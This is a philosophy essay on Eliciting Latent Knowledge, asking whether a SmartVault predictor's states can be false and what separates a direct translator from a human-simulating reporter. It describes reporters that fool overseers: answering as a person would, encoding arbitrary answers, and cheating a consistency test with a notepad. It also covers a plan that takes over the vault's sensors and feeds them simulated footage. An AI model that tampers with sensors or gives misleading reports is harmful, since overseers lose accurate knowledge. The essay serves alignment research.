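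The accuracy standard applies to what researchers read off the representation, usually with a probe, a separate model that takes some of the language model's internal activations and outputs a verdict on a sentence. The verdicts should be reasonably accurate on sentences about which one would expect the model to have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein want this because attributing beliefs is meant to explain why the model does so well. They prefer accuracy to requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the evidence, because accuracy is much easier to test and true beliefs explain success better. They consider the alternative because someone who controlled the training data could trick a model into terrible beliefs that its evidence supported.

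A predictor can still have a false belief about the diamond, because the standard applies to a collection of beliefs and not to each one. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this standard with the principle of charity that the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis used to think about interpretation. Someone interpreting a speaker of an unknown language starts by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room. That assumption connects the speaker's words to the world. Once the words have meanings, the interpreter can discover that the speaker is wrong about monetary policy.

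The predictor's state works in the same way. If we read it as "there is a diamond on the pedestal", it is true on 97 nights in a hundred, which is accurate enough by any sensible standard, and false on the other three. If we insisted on accuracy every night, we would have to give up this reading and would lose the 97 true beliefs along with the three false ones.

However, accuracy alone can't identify beliefs. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones, and the probes scored well. Levinstein and Herrmann then added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had learned something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the new ones. More varied sentences would help, but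 researchers can only test on claims whose truth people have already settled, so the tests can't distinguish "true" from "true and easy to verify online".

A probe can also report a truth that the predictor doesn't believe. Suppose the predictor records a scratch on the display case but ignores it. A probe trained on the facts might still learn to use the scratch to answer "no" when asked whether the diamond is there. The owner would welcome that answer, but it fails the standard of use, because the predictor forecast the night's events as if the diamond were there.

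### Who checks the truth reporter

A remaining objection is that a truth reporter amounts to a second, better predictor, which would need its own reporter and another system to check it.

One response is to build the better predictor so that it needs no separate reporter. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a predictor that assigns probabilities directly to statements in ordinary language. Before training, another process rewrites the source material to separate "someone claimed that x" from "x". Most sources become records of what somebody claimed, and only material like direct measurements, completed computations and proven statements goes in as fact. People can then ask how probable it is that the diamond is on the pedestal, rather than how probable it is that an onlooker would say so. If this worked, it would remove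 the human simulator's main shortcut.

The translation problem also arises for facts that nobody has observed directly. Something has to determine what a sentence about such a fact means inside the predictor, and Bengio and colleagues say that the broader pattern of evidence must do this, since the wording alone can't. They give requirements for the rewriting process but no finished algorithm. Their predictor is meant to give the probabilities that follow from its starting assumptions and training data, which doesn't guarantee truth. They state that their use of "honesty" allows for fallibility, and that their safety result holds relative to those probabilities and not to the actual world. This predictor would also fail to detect a replica that leaves no trace in the data.

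The regress does stop for simple checks. A guard's testing device that beeps for real diamonds needs no translator, because people know what the beep means. The device doesn't have to be infallible either. If it catches nine replicas in ten and wrongly rejects one diamond in a hundred, the share of false "yes" answers falls from about one in 33 before the test to about one in 320 among the stones that pass. A second test of the same quality brings this down to about one in 3,200 if its errors are independent of the first one's. If any replica good enough to pass the first test also passes the second, repeating the test adds nothing.

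So the charge holds for a truth reporter meant to answer every question, including those people have no way to check, but not for a modest one that answers a few questions with instruments people understand. An owner can use the modest kind alongside the reporter of beliefs.

### Reporting the belief and checking the predictor

The reporter should pass on what the predictor believes, and somebody else should check how often the predictor is right. For example, the reporter tells the owner that the predictor gives the diamond a 97 per cent chance of staying where it is, and guards test the stone after a random sample of nights. If they find a replica on three nights in a hundred, the owner can trust the figure for plans like these. If they find one on thirty nights in a hundred, the owner should discount the figure or buy better sensors.

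A reporter can also be right only by accident, when its mistranslation cancels the predictor's mistake. Separate scores for honesty and accuracy, like those that Ren and colleagues give, would show both faults if people could measure the predictor's belief without relying on the reporter.

This arrangement gives the advocate of truth most of what they asked for, except where a single failure would be a disaster. In those cases, a guard would find out too late, so the owner has to test the predictor on lower-stakes cases first or reject the plan.

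It also assumes that the guard who finds a replica has caught the predictor in a mistake. But if the predictor's state means only "a diamond, or something the predictor cannot tell from one", the state was true that night too. Judged by accuracy, this reading is better than the ordinary one, "a diamond", because it is right on all hundred nights.

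## The view that the predictor's states are never false

There is a serious argument for the reading that is right on all hundred nights. Some philosophers tried to explain how a physical thing can be about anything by proposing that a state is about whatever causes it. Applied strictly, this proposal implies that the predictor's state has the disjunctive content "a diamond, or something the predictor cannot tell from one".

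### Content from causes

Judy and Trudy are identical twins, so a photograph of Judy resembles both of them equally. Resemblance therefore can't be what makes it a picture of Judy. It is a picture of her because she, not Trudy, played the right part in producing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the modern causal theories to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe, who used cases like this to argue that what a representation is about depends on its causes.

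The simplest such theory is the **crude causal theory**, named by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. On this theory, each occurrence of a symbol stands for whatever caused it, and the symbol type stands for the property that reliably causes its occurrences. Cummins's *Covariance II* quotes a stricter wording from Fodor's 1987 book *Psychosemantics*, in which a symbol expresses a property if it is a law of nature that all and only things with that property cause the symbol.

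Error is hard to fit into this theory, as Fodor (1984) explains in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*. A situation can cause a symbol only if it actually obtains. If that situation is also the condition for the symbol to be true, then the symbol is true.

One way to allow for false states is to say that a state means whatever usually causes it. Diamonds usually cause the predictor's state, so it means "a diamond", and it is false when a replica occasionally causes it. Fodor objects with the disjunction problem. Diamonds and undetected replicas both cause the state, so it matches "a diamond or an undetected replica" better than it matches either alone. If a state means what it matches best, it means the disjunction, and it is true even when a replica causes it. Cummins makes the general point that any reason a crude causal theorist has for thinking that a state misrepresents its cause is a better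 reason for thinking that somebody has misdescribed its content.

Calling replicas unreliable causes doesn't help because, as Cummins points out, a cause becomes reliable once we describe it in enough detail. For example, a replica with exactly the right cut, in the usual light and under a working camera, produces the state every time.

The problem remains even though replicas are rare. Fodor reports Fred Dretske's example of a planet with two liquids that look alike, H₂O and another called XYZ. Someone there learns the word "water" only from samples of XYZ. Dretske holds that this person's belief that a glass contains water is the belief that it contains H₂O or XYZ, because H₂O would have produced the same belief. By that rule, a predictor's state has disjunctive content if a good enough replica would have produced that state, even if the predictor has never met a replica.

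### Information requires certainty

Dretske gave this kind of theory an exact form in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. As Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restates the definition, a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

Pr(s is F | r and k) = 1, while Pr(s is F | k) < 1.

A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the probability of petrol is 1, given the reading and k, which is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. Information is therefore never false, so Dretske says that false information is not a kind of information.

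A probability threshold below 1 would cause three problems. With a threshold of 0.9, a signal could carry the information that the diamond is there (probability 0.91) and the information that the lights are on (0.91), but not that both are true, since the probability of both might be below 0.9. Information could also be lost along a chain even if every link passed it on, because small chances of error at each link add up. And carrying information would no longer be enough for knowledge. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, a person who draws one without looking doesn't know that it is red, even though the probability is 0.94.

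The definition allows some possibilities to be set aside. A voltmeter's spring could in principle turn to putty, but nobody counts that when working out what the needle shows. Dretske calls such fixed background facts channel conditions. Where nobody can make a perfect replica of a diamond, an owner can reasonably treat the absence of replicas as a channel condition, so that the predictor's state carries the information that a diamond is there. If replicas are a real possibility, the state doesn't carry that information. Dretske gives the similar example of the twins Jimmy and Johnny. Nobody can learn that Jimmy is home by seeing him walk in if it might have been Johnny, however rarely Johnny comes home at that hour.

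Dretske takes a state's content to be the most specific piece of information it carries, the piece from which the others follow. Without some amendment, this account implies that the state can never be false. Dretske says outright that beliefs must be capable of misrepresenting, and he tried to allow for this by letting only a learning period determine what a state means. Fodor later tried ranking a state's causes by which depend on which.

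### The vault in numbers

Suppose that the diamond is present on 95 per cent of all nights, that there has been an undetected swap on 1 per cent, and that the diamond is gone and the predictor has detected the loss on the other 4 per cent. (The earlier figure of 97 in a hundred was for nights on which the predictor was already in the state in question.) Suppose also that any swap takes place before the opening footage, so that whatever is on the pedestal can be a cause of the predictor's state. Call the state S. It occurs when the diamond is present and after an undetected swap, and at no other time. Then

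P(S) = 0.95 + 0.01 = 0.96;

P(diamond | S) = 0.95 / 0.96 ≈ 0.99;

P(diamond or undetected fake | S) = 0.96 / 0.96 = 1.

By Dretske's condition, S carries the information that there is a diamond or an undetected fake, which had a probability of only 0.96 beforehand. S doesn't carry the information that there is a diamond, or the information that there is an undetected fake. Of these three candidates, only "a diamond or an undetected fake" qualifies, so it is the content of S.

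Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, objects to requiring a probability of 1, though he doesn't think the objection is fatal to Dretske's general plan. With a threshold of 0.98, "a diamond" would qualify too. It is more specific than the disjunction, so it would be the content, and S would be false after an undetected swap. But with a threshold of 0.995 the content would be the disjunction again, and nothing about the vault favours one threshold over the other. The lower threshold also admits irrelevant facts. If the street has a power cut on one night in 200, independently of everything in the vault, then "there is a diamond and the street has power" has a probability of about 0.985 given S. This is more specific than "a diamond", so it would become the content, and S would be partly about the electricity supply.

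Conditional probability is only one way to measure how well a state matches a situation. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, note that Fodor's talk of "correlation" makes sense if he means conditional probability, and that statisticians mean something else. Their usual measure, Pearson's coefficient, is

r(H, E) = [P(H and E) − P(H)P(E)] / √[P(H)P(not H)P(E)P(not E)].

It is 1 when H and E always occur together, 0 when they are independent and negative when each makes the other less likely. For "a diamond" and S it comes to

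r = (0.95 − 0.95 × 0.96) / √(0.95 × 0.05 × 0.96 × 0.04) ≈ 0.89.

For the disjunction it is 1, because S occurs on exactly the nights when the disjunction is true. So the disjunction does better on both measures.

### Whether probabilities can single out the diamond

A different rule might still give "a diamond" as the state's content. Roche and Sober examine theories on which only a state's causes and their probabilities fix its content. They begin with eight rules, two of which are equivalent. The seven distinct rules give these results for the vault.

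| S means X if … | "A diamond" | "An undetected fake" | The disjunction | Content of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(X given S) is 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | The disjunction |
| P(S given X) is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | All three |
| S makes X more probable | 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.0100 to 0.0104 | 0.96 to 1 | All three |
| P(X given S) is the highest | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | The disjunction |
| P(S given X) is the highest | 1 | 1 | 1 | None, because of a tie |
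| S raises the probability of X the most | 0.0396 | 0.0004 | 0.0400 | The disjunction |
| X raises the probability of S the most | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | None, because of a tie |

None of the seven rules picks out "a diamond" alone. Roche and Sober prove that the first and fourth cannot do so in any case of this kind, because adding an alternative that sometimes accompanies the state always makes the whole disjunction more probable. They also prove that the other five can pick out a single alternative under some probabilities, but in their example the second alternative makes the state less likely. In the vault, an undetected fake makes S more likely, raising its probability from 0.96 to 1.

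Changing the candidates shows why that matters. Suppose a loss is detected on 4 per cent of nights. On 3 per cent the predictor recognises a replica, and on the other 1 per cent the pedestal is empty. The correlation of S with "a diamond" is still 0.89, but its correlation with "a diamond or a replica", counting every replica, good or bad, is only 0.49. The second figure is lower because S occurs on only a quarter of the nights with a replica, so a replica makes S much less likely. By this measure S means "a diamond", so it is false after an undetected swap.

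So a theory based on correlation can allow for error. In *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, Sober, Shapiro and Roche argue that if a belief has a certain content exactly when the two are positively correlated, misrepresentation is obviously possible. The vault example supports this, since S is strongly correlated with "a diamond" but sometimes occurs when there is no diamond.

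This is a good reply to the claim that correlation by itself rules out mistakes, but a weaker one to the claim that S in particular is never mistaken. S is positively correlated with all three candidates, even "an undetected fake" (about 0.02), so by the simple rule it has all three contents and is partly true and partly false on every night it occurs. Choosing the best-correlated content avoids this, but that content is "a diamond" only if the candidates don't include "a diamond or a replica the predictor cannot recognise". Some theorists exclude such candidates by admitting only natural kinds, but that restriction doesn't come from the probabilities. Sober and colleagues also identify circumstances in which natural selection would lead organisms to form the simple belief instead of the disjunctive one, but that explanation relies on a history of selection as well as on correlation.

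The probabilities also raise a problem for the advocate of disjunctive content. Roche and Sober test whether a theory can make a belief be about a dog rather than the pattern of light that the dog casts on the retina. None of their original rules, and none of 240 combinations of them, passes both this test and the test about disjunctions. The same problem arises for the vault. A network goes into S exactly when it receives one of a certain set of inputs, so "one of those inputs has arrived" also has a probability of 1 given S and a correlation of 1 with it. If a perfect match is the reason for preferring the disjunction to "a diamond", it is an equally good reason for saying that S is only about camera data. Roche and Sober found another rule that passes both tests by comparing squared probabilities, but they don't endorse it. That rule fails whenever each alternative makes the state more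 likely, as each does here.

### What speaks for disjunctive content

An advocate of the view can point out that it does not rely on purposes or norms. Saying that S ought to occur only with diamonds holds the predictor to a standard, and that standard needs a source. The view instead derives S's disjunctive content from the facts about when S occurs, which anyone could in principle establish by experiment.

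Fodor points out that when a voltmeter with corroded terminals reads zero, we say the reading is wrong, and don't reinterpret it as "no voltage or corroded terminals", because we know what voltmeters are for. The diameter of a coin in somebody's pocket changes with both the air temperature and the temperature of the body next to it. Fodor sees no grounds for saying that the diameter represents one of these and is sometimes wrong because of the other. He finds the disjunction argument persuasive for things that have no purpose. He even ends his paper by accepting that there is no misrepresentation in normal circumstances, if a workable theory requires this, though he still expects errors in abnormal ones.

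The view is also consistent with the predictor's accurate forecast after an undetected swap. Joan, who mistook a fox for a cat, could be surprised when the animal barked, whereas nothing in the predictor's training would count against S.

Some predictors are still better than others on this view, because their states rule out more. Dretske measures information in bits, so a throw of a die, which leaves one possibility out of six, yields log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits. S rules out 4 per cent of nights and yields −log₂ 0.96 ≈ 0.059 bits. A state that occurred only with real diamonds would rule out 5 per cent and yield −log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.074 bits. An owner could describe the predictor's failure on the night of the swap as a lack of detail, and buy better sensors for the same reason as before.

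Sometimes the disjunctive reading, on which the predictor's diamond variable stands for "the real diamond, or the one in the simulation", is even the more natural one. Alignment researchers have discussed a plan that takes over every sensor and feeds it the data it would have produced if the vault had done nothing, so that the footage from then on shows a simulated diamond. A predictor that predicts this no longer needs to keep track of the real diamond, since nothing that happens to it will affect the footage. The predictor can save computation by reusing its diamond variable for the simulated diamond, which behaves exactly as the real one would have behaved in an undisturbed vault. The variable then has the value "on the pedestal" even if a thief has carried the real diamond off. It would be odd to call this a mistake, because the predictor is using the variable as it needs to and gets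 the footage right.

This example supports disjunctive content for one variable but not for the predictor's whole state. Reusing the variable is safe only if the footage will never go back to showing the real room, so the predictor must somehow have registered that the plan takes over the sensors. Its whole state therefore differs from its state on an ordinary night, and an owner who asked about tampering as well as the diamond could still get a useful answer. In a harder version, the plan builds another AI that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor can foresee that the footage will look undisturbed but not what this AI will do, much as a chess player can foresee losing to a grandmaster without foreseeing the moves. It may never work out whether anyone tampers with the sensors, so the owner would have to ask whether the plan builds such an AI, but no question of this kind would help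 after an undetected swap.

### What the view leaves unexplained

Roche and Sober accept that a few kinds of belief might never be false, but say that a theory on which misrepresentation is impossible goes too far. An advocate could reply that this assumes what is in dispute. A better objection comes from cases where the predictor's forecast fails. Suppose the fake screen in front of the camera fools the predictor, which forecasts an undisturbed diamond, and the screen later rips. The obvious explanation is that the predictor took the screen for the room. If its state meant "a diamond, or a screen that looks like one", the state was true, but the advocate still has to explain why the predictor made a forecast that suited only the diamond. Nobody can treat that forecast as true, because the later footage contradicts it. So the advocate can deny that the state was mistaken, but still has to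 accept that the predictor made a mistake somewhere. The objection doesn't apply to a perfect replica under a working camera, because no forecast fails in that case.

Fitting everything that the state responds to is also less clearly an advantage than it looks, because some causes of a state are plainly not part of what it means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a person who hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of a dog. The question caused the thought, but the person has no false belief. A causal theorist must still explain why the thought means "dog" and not "dog or question about Fido". The disjunction problem can therefore arise without a mistake, so accepting that states are never false doesn't solve it.

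The predictor is in this position most of the time, because the search gives it thousands of plans to evaluate and the vault carries out very few of them. Each time it predicts that a plan would leave the diamond on its pedestal, its diamond variable has the same value as on an ordinary night, but the cause is the plan under consideration. The predictor has no false belief about a plan that nobody carries out; it has only computed what would happen. Yet on the crude causal theory, the variable's content becomes "a diamond, an undetected fake, or a plan of this sort being considered". An advocate who wants to exclude the last part needs a way to separate the causes that settle content from those that don't, and that might also exclude the fake.

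Another difficulty is that the owner's question is usually about the future. Roche and Sober exclude propositions about the future from the start, since what hasn't happened yet can't have caused a present state. A purely causal theory can therefore explain what S means about the pedestal now, but it needs some addition before any state of the predictor can be about where the diamond will be once the plan is complete.

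### Translating through reality

Christiano and colleagues come closest to a theory of content in their footnote on translating through reality. They suppose that the predictor's Bayes net and the human one each have some "real" correspondence with the world "which causes the predictions to be good". They say that a better philosophical account of this correspondence is one possible approach to the whole problem, though perhaps not a necessary one.

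Taken literally, going through reality would mean checking what is actually on the pedestal. After an undetected swap, the direct translator would then answer "no diamond", making it a truth reporter. That can't be the intended meaning, because the direct translator reads only the predictor's state. The correspondence must be between the state and what it represents, whether or not the world is that way.

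Their remark about good predictions doesn't determine which correspondence that is. If S corresponds to "a diamond", the correspondence accounts for the accurate forecasts on the 95 per cent of nights when there is one, but not for the accurate forecast after an undetected swap. If S corresponds to "a diamond or an undetected fake", the correspondence accounts for both, so the disjunction does slightly better by the footnote's standard. But the disjunction leaves the second half of the translation without a definite result, because the right value for the diamond's location in the human net is "inside the SmartVault" if there is a diamond on the pedestal, but may be "inside a robber's pack" if there is a fake.

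## What separates a direct translator from other reporters once mistakes are ruled out

The translation omits the diamond's location only if S has disjunctive content. If S means "a diamond", the human node gets the value "inside the SmartVault", and the direct translator answers "yes" whenever S occurs. Under this ordinary reading, S is sometimes false, and the reporters answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" as follows.

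| Reporter | Diamond present | Detected swap | Undetected swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | Yes | No | Yes |
| Human simulator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Truth reporter | Yes | No | No |

The direct translator and the truth reporter differ only after an undetected swap, the one case where the predictor is mistaken. Suppose, as before, that out of a hundred nights, the diamond is present on 95, there has been an undetected swap on one, and the predictor has detected the loss on the other four. If the camera hides the loss on all four, the direct translator disagrees with the truth reporter on one night and with the human simulator on four.

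A reporter that reads only the predictor's state has to give the same answer in the first and last columns, which leaves four possible rows. "Yes, no, yes" is right on 99 nights, "yes, yes, yes" on 95, "no, no, no" on five and "no, yes, no" on one. The direct translator gives the first of these rows, so it is the most accurate reporter that works from the state alone. The simple explanation for its one wrong answer is that the predictor mistakes the replica for the diamond and the translator reports that belief. Someone who holds that the predictor's states are never false has to explain the wrong answer differently.

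### Three ways to answer from a state that is never false

Now suppose the state S means "a diamond or an undetected fake", which is true every night S occurs. A detected swap puts the predictor in a different state, which represents the theft, so the translator can still answer "no" in that case. But S is consistent with both "yes" and "no".

The owner wants the translator to give a definite answer, report only what is in the predictor's state, and use the word "diamond" as the owner does. If S has this content, no translator can do all three. It can hedge, go beyond the state to find the true answer, or change what "diamond" means.

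A hedging translator answers, "There is a diamond, or a fake that the predictor can't detect." This is true whenever S occurs, and the owner still gets a plain "no" after a detected swap. But the translator never reports that the predictor believes there is a diamond, even on the 95 nights when there is one. An advocate of disjunctive content would reply that nothing is missing, because the predictor believes nothing more specific than the hedged answer. The owner may still want to know which possibility the forecast depends on. When a fake screen fools the predictor and later rips, the forecast is wrong because it shows the footage a diamond would have produced. The hedged answer doesn't tell the owner that the forecast depended on there being a diamond.

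Hedging also spreads to other answers. Suppose the guards sometimes rehearse a robbery so convincingly that the predictor can't tell it from a real one, while the diamond stays in the vault behind a panel. The predictor then enters its theft state during rehearsals too, so by the same rule that state means "a theft or an undetected rehearsal", and the translator can no longer answer with a plain "no". Applying the rule everywhere turns every answer into "this, or something the predictor can't tell from it". An owner who heard that every night would soon ignore the second half and act on the first, which is the ordinary translation with its occasional mistakes.

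A translator can also express uncertainty as a probability. *ELK Thought Dump* (Demski, 2022) proposes a reporter that gives the probability of whatever people ask about, conditional on a full record of the predictor's computation. The probability comes from a separate model that covers both the predictor and the outside world, so nobody has to decide what S means. This reporter would give the diamond a probability of 0.95 / 0.96, or about 99 per cent, when the predictor is in S, and zero after a detected swap.

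The 99 per cent measures how good a sign of a diamond S is, which can differ from the predictor's own confidence. An overcautious predictor might give the diamond only 80 per cent, and the reporter would still answer 99. The reporter also picks up evidence that the predictor ignores. Take the scratch on the display case that the predictor records but gives no weight, and suppose it appears on half of the nights with an undetected fake and on one in a thousand of the nights with a diamond. When the record includes the scratch, the probability of a diamond is

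(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 0.16.

The predictor's confidence has not changed, but the reporter's answer has dropped to 16 per cent. An owner would welcome the warning, though it comes from the separate model, so the reporter has become partly a truth reporter.

Demski acknowledges that meaning of this kind is never specific, since it ties each state to "a cloud of probabilities" instead of one claim. Demski also sees a practical obstacle, because the separate model must already specify how human words apply to whatever kind of world the predictor's concepts describe. Someone therefore has to solve a translation problem before using the model to translate.

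Suppose instead that the owner insists on "yes" or "no" in plain English. If every state of the predictor is true, and a faithful translation of a true state is true, then everything a faithful translator says is true. "Yes" is false after an undetected swap, so it can't be a faithful translation of S. The only row of definite answers without a falsehood is "yes, no, no", which belongs to the truth reporter. Nobody can produce that row from S alone, so the reporter would need a guard or a better sensor, and its answer would no longer depend only on the predictor's state.

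### Changing what "diamond" means

The remaining possibility is to keep the answers "yes, no, yes" but take the translator's word "diamond" to mean "a diamond or a fake the predictor can't detect". Then "yes" is true after an undetected swap, "no" is true after a detected one, and the translator has gone no further than S.

But we can reinterpret the human simulator's words just as freely. If its word "diamond" means "a diamond or what looks like one to a person watching the footage", then all its answers are true as well, because the camera shows a diamond in all three situations.

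| Reporter | "Diamond" in its answers | Answers | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | A diamond or a fake the predictor can't detect | Yes, no, yes | None |
| Human simulator | A diamond or what looks like one to a person | Yes, yes, yes | None |
| Truth reporter | A diamond | Yes, no, no | None |

On the generous reading, the human simulator is also a translator, but of a different part of the predictor. This holds even if, as an advocate could object, the licence covers only what the predictor's states mean and not how the footage looks to a person. The predictor must represent the footage it forecasts, since that is its output, and the human simulator reads exactly this part of its state. Its "yes" is then a faithful report that the footage will show what a person would take for a diamond.

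The simulator translates the wrong part, because the owner asked about the diamond and not the footage. But this objection relies on what the owner means by "diamond", and the owner doesn't mean "a diamond or a good enough fake" either. If the owner's meaning counts against the simulator, it also counts against the translator's "yes" after an undetected swap.

The Alignment Research Center ran into a similar problem with entries for its prize. Several people proposed rewarding a reporter when its answers helped a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations (the numbers the network computes internally). A reporter could earn that reward by using its answers as a code. When people are unsure about a question, the reporter can answer it arbitrarily, and the second AI can learn what each answer stands for. Many of these answers are false in English, even though they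 are accurate and informative under the code. The Alignment Research Center counted this as a failure, but it would have been a success if a reporter could choose what its words mean.

We can find out what the owner means by asking about hypothetical cases. Christiano and colleagues say that a model understands a question if, for example, it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about its terms. If we asked the owner, "If a thief took the stone and left a perfect replica, would the diamond still be in the vault?", the owner would say no. A model that can predict this answer has enough information to reject the disjunctive reading of the owner's word. This leaves open what S means, because a state's content can differ from the meaning of a word people use.

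Some words need a generous reading. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that knows about viruses, working for people who explain the flu by miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party and miasma is people's only explanation for such clusters, the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern they use the word for. If someone poisoned the guests, it should not, because the poisoner has only reproduced the pattern. They consider the case too unclear to count against any training strategy, but the limit they draw also applies to the vault. A replica looks like a diamond because somebody made it look like one, so it is not a diamond even under a generous reading of the word.

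### What survives when word meanings stay fixed

Suppose "diamond" means a diamond in every reporter's answers. After a detected swap, which happens on four nights in a hundred, a hedging translator and a truth reporter both answer "no", while the human simulator falsely answers "yes". This difference doesn't depend on whether any of the predictor's states can be false, because the theft state is true on those nights under both the ordinary and the disjunctive reading.

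Ruling out false states therefore removes only the difference between the direct translator and the truth reporter. A translator that hedges never contradicts the truth reporter, because it gives no definite answer where the two would have disagreed. If the translator must instead answer truly, it is a truth reporter. Someone who believes that S is always true can still want a reporter that reveals detected swaps and explain why a human simulator is a bad one. The 2021 proposal was mainly about detected swaps, so most of the problem it describes remains.

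Defenders of belief reporting want a reporter that gives definite answers in the owner's words and reports the predictor's beliefs even when they are false. Someone who rules out mistakes by the predictor can't describe such a reporter.

The Game of Life example shows how much depends on fixed meanings. There, people see only the number of live cells in large blocks, and Christiano and colleagues give the translator a function that turns the name of each object into the exact pattern of cells it stands for. One object, called D, is something of size five that moves diagonally. The translator adds up the predictor's probabilities p(h) for all histories h that contain D's pattern at the right place and time. Suppose someone replaces the pattern with "anything that produces the counts people associate with D". The translator now computes

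Σ p(h), summed over the histories h whose counts look like D to a person.

The human simulator's sum multiplies each p(h) by q, the probability a person would give D after seeing the counts. If people are always certain one way or the other, q is 1 for histories whose counts look like D and 0 for the rest. The two sums are then equal, so changing one entry in the dictionary has turned the direct translator into the human simulator.

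Giving different answers to different states of the predictor also doesn't make a reporter a direct translator. The human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same, so some prize entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could use the predictor's state as a random seed, a number that fixes the outcome of an otherwise arbitrary choice, to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the footage. Such a reporter might answer "no" when the predictor is in S and "yes" when it represents the theft. It would distinguish the two states perfectly but be right on only one night in a hundred. Ruling it out requires specifying which answer goes with which state, and that again requires a fixed meaning for "diamond".

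### Who is responsible for a false answer

On the ordinary reading, a false answer can come from a mistaken predictor or an unfaithful reporter. If the predictor's states are never false, only the reporter can be the source of the error. Any answer that follows from what a true state represents is also true, so a false answer doesn't follow from the state, and the reporter must have added something.

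This changes how we attribute the false answers from the hundred nights. On the ordinary reading, the direct translator's one false answer comes from an error in the predictor. The human simulator gives five false answers. A better reporter would have avoided four of them, but even a perfect translator would have given the fifth, which came after the undetected swap. If S is always true, all six false answers count as reporter errors and none as predictor errors.

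Someone relying on the score sheet would wrongly conclude that the direct translator needs fixing, when only a better predictor or better sensors could help.

An advocate of disjunctive content can still draw part of the distinction between the direct translator and the human simulator. The human simulator contradicts the predictor's state after a detected swap, which is a worse fault than reporting something more specific than the state supports, as the direct translator does after an undetected swap. An owner who sees a reporter make the lesser error could conclude that the state was too vague and buy better sensors. This is a good answer where the predictor had too little information.

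Explaining mistakes without false beliefs works less well when the predictor had the information and ignored it. If the predictor records the scratch on the display case but gives it no weight, its state already strongly indicates a fake, so it has done well by the standard of what its state indicates. Its forecast is also accurate, because the replica looks just like the diamond. The ordinary explanation is that the predictor wrongly believes the diamond is there despite evidence against it, and so needs more training. An advocate who rejects false beliefs has to find the fault in how the predictor uses its state, and therefore has to explain what correct use would be.

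The guards' tests would also no longer measure how often the predictor is wrong. Demski imagines two limited agents, Alice and Bob, and notes that Alice can judge whether Bob's beliefs are true only by comparing them with her own. She translates both into a shared language and checks whether they match. A guard who finds a replica checks the predictor's belief in the same way. The guard believes "no diamond", the translation of S is "a diamond", and the mismatch counts as an error by the predictor. If people respond to every mismatch by translating S differently, the guard and the predictor can never disagree.

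The division of blame matters less for judging training strategies. Under the test that Christiano and colleagues use, the translator isn't at fault after an undetected swap, whichever content S has, because the predictor doesn't know better on either reading. The division matters most to someone who has a working vault and a missing diamond and must decide what to repair.

### Interpretations that make any consistent answers true

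Reinterpreting "diamond" is one case of a much more general trick. The Alignment Forum contributor who distinguished beliefs, information and knowledge describes it using formal logic, where sentences are true or false only relative to an interpretation. An interpretation specifies a collection of objects, which object each name stands for, and which objects each description applies to. The contributor treats the parts of the predictor's network as the objects and people's answers as the sentences. Training a translator then amounts to searching for a dictionary that maps words to parts of the network in a way that makes the answers true.

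Such dictionaries are easy to find. Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of names, properties, "all" and "some", is true under some interpretation. Suppose that, after a detected swap, a person watching the footage would say that the diamond is in the vault, the robber is not in the vault, and the robber is not the diamond. If "the diamond" names unit 7 of the network, "the robber" names unit 12, and "is in the vault" applies only to unit 7, then all three answers are true, whatever the units are doing and whatever the predictor represents about the theft.

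The contributor calls a reporter a "Gödelizer" if it works out what a person would say, then constructs an interpretation of the network under which that answer is true. In the vault, it gives the same answers as the human simulator, but it also has an interpretation to support them. Someone who asked only that a translator's answers be true of the predictor under some interpretation would have to accept the Gödelizer.

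Asking more questions gives limited help. An answer that follows logically from earlier ones is automatically true under the same dictionary, so checking it reveals nothing. When a person gives a new answer that doesn't follow, the Gödelizer can build a new dictionary. The contributor suggests that penalizing computing time might encourage it to reuse a dictionary, but doubts that this would hold it to just one. A human translator faces a stricter test because speakers of both languages can object to a bad translation, whereas the Gödelizer gets feedback only from the people whose answers its dictionary is meant to fit.

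The theorem does not always apply when the objects must be parts of a network, because some consistent sets of sentences are true only of infinitely many objects and a network has finitely many parts. This hardly matters for simple questions about a vault. If the answers only name things and describe them, without "all" or "some", they need at most one object for each name, and a large network has billions of parts.

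A more serious limitation is that the dictionary ignores how the network works, since nothing in the example depends on what unit 7 computes. We can therefore ask for more than true sentences. If some part of the network really represents the diamond being in the vault, changing that part should affect the rest of the network as if the diamond were gone.

Demski proposes a test along these lines. Besides answering questions, the reporter must be able to alter the predictor so that it reasons as if some answer had been different. The reporter then answers further questions from the altered predictor, without being told what changed. People compare these answers with what they would expect in the altered situation. A dictionary that picks unit 7 at random will usually fail, because altering unit 7 won't make the predictor reason as if there had been a theft.

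But Demski also describes how the reporter could cheat by using a small part of the predictor as a notepad. If the reporter is told to suppose that the diamond is gone, it writes that supposition in the notepad. When it is asked a question, it reads the note and works out what a person would conclude under that supposition, making almost no use of the rest of the predictor. An observer might become suspicious because the reporter looks in the same place whatever the question. Demski leaves open whether a better test could be based on that suspicion.

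### Cheap interpretations in real networks

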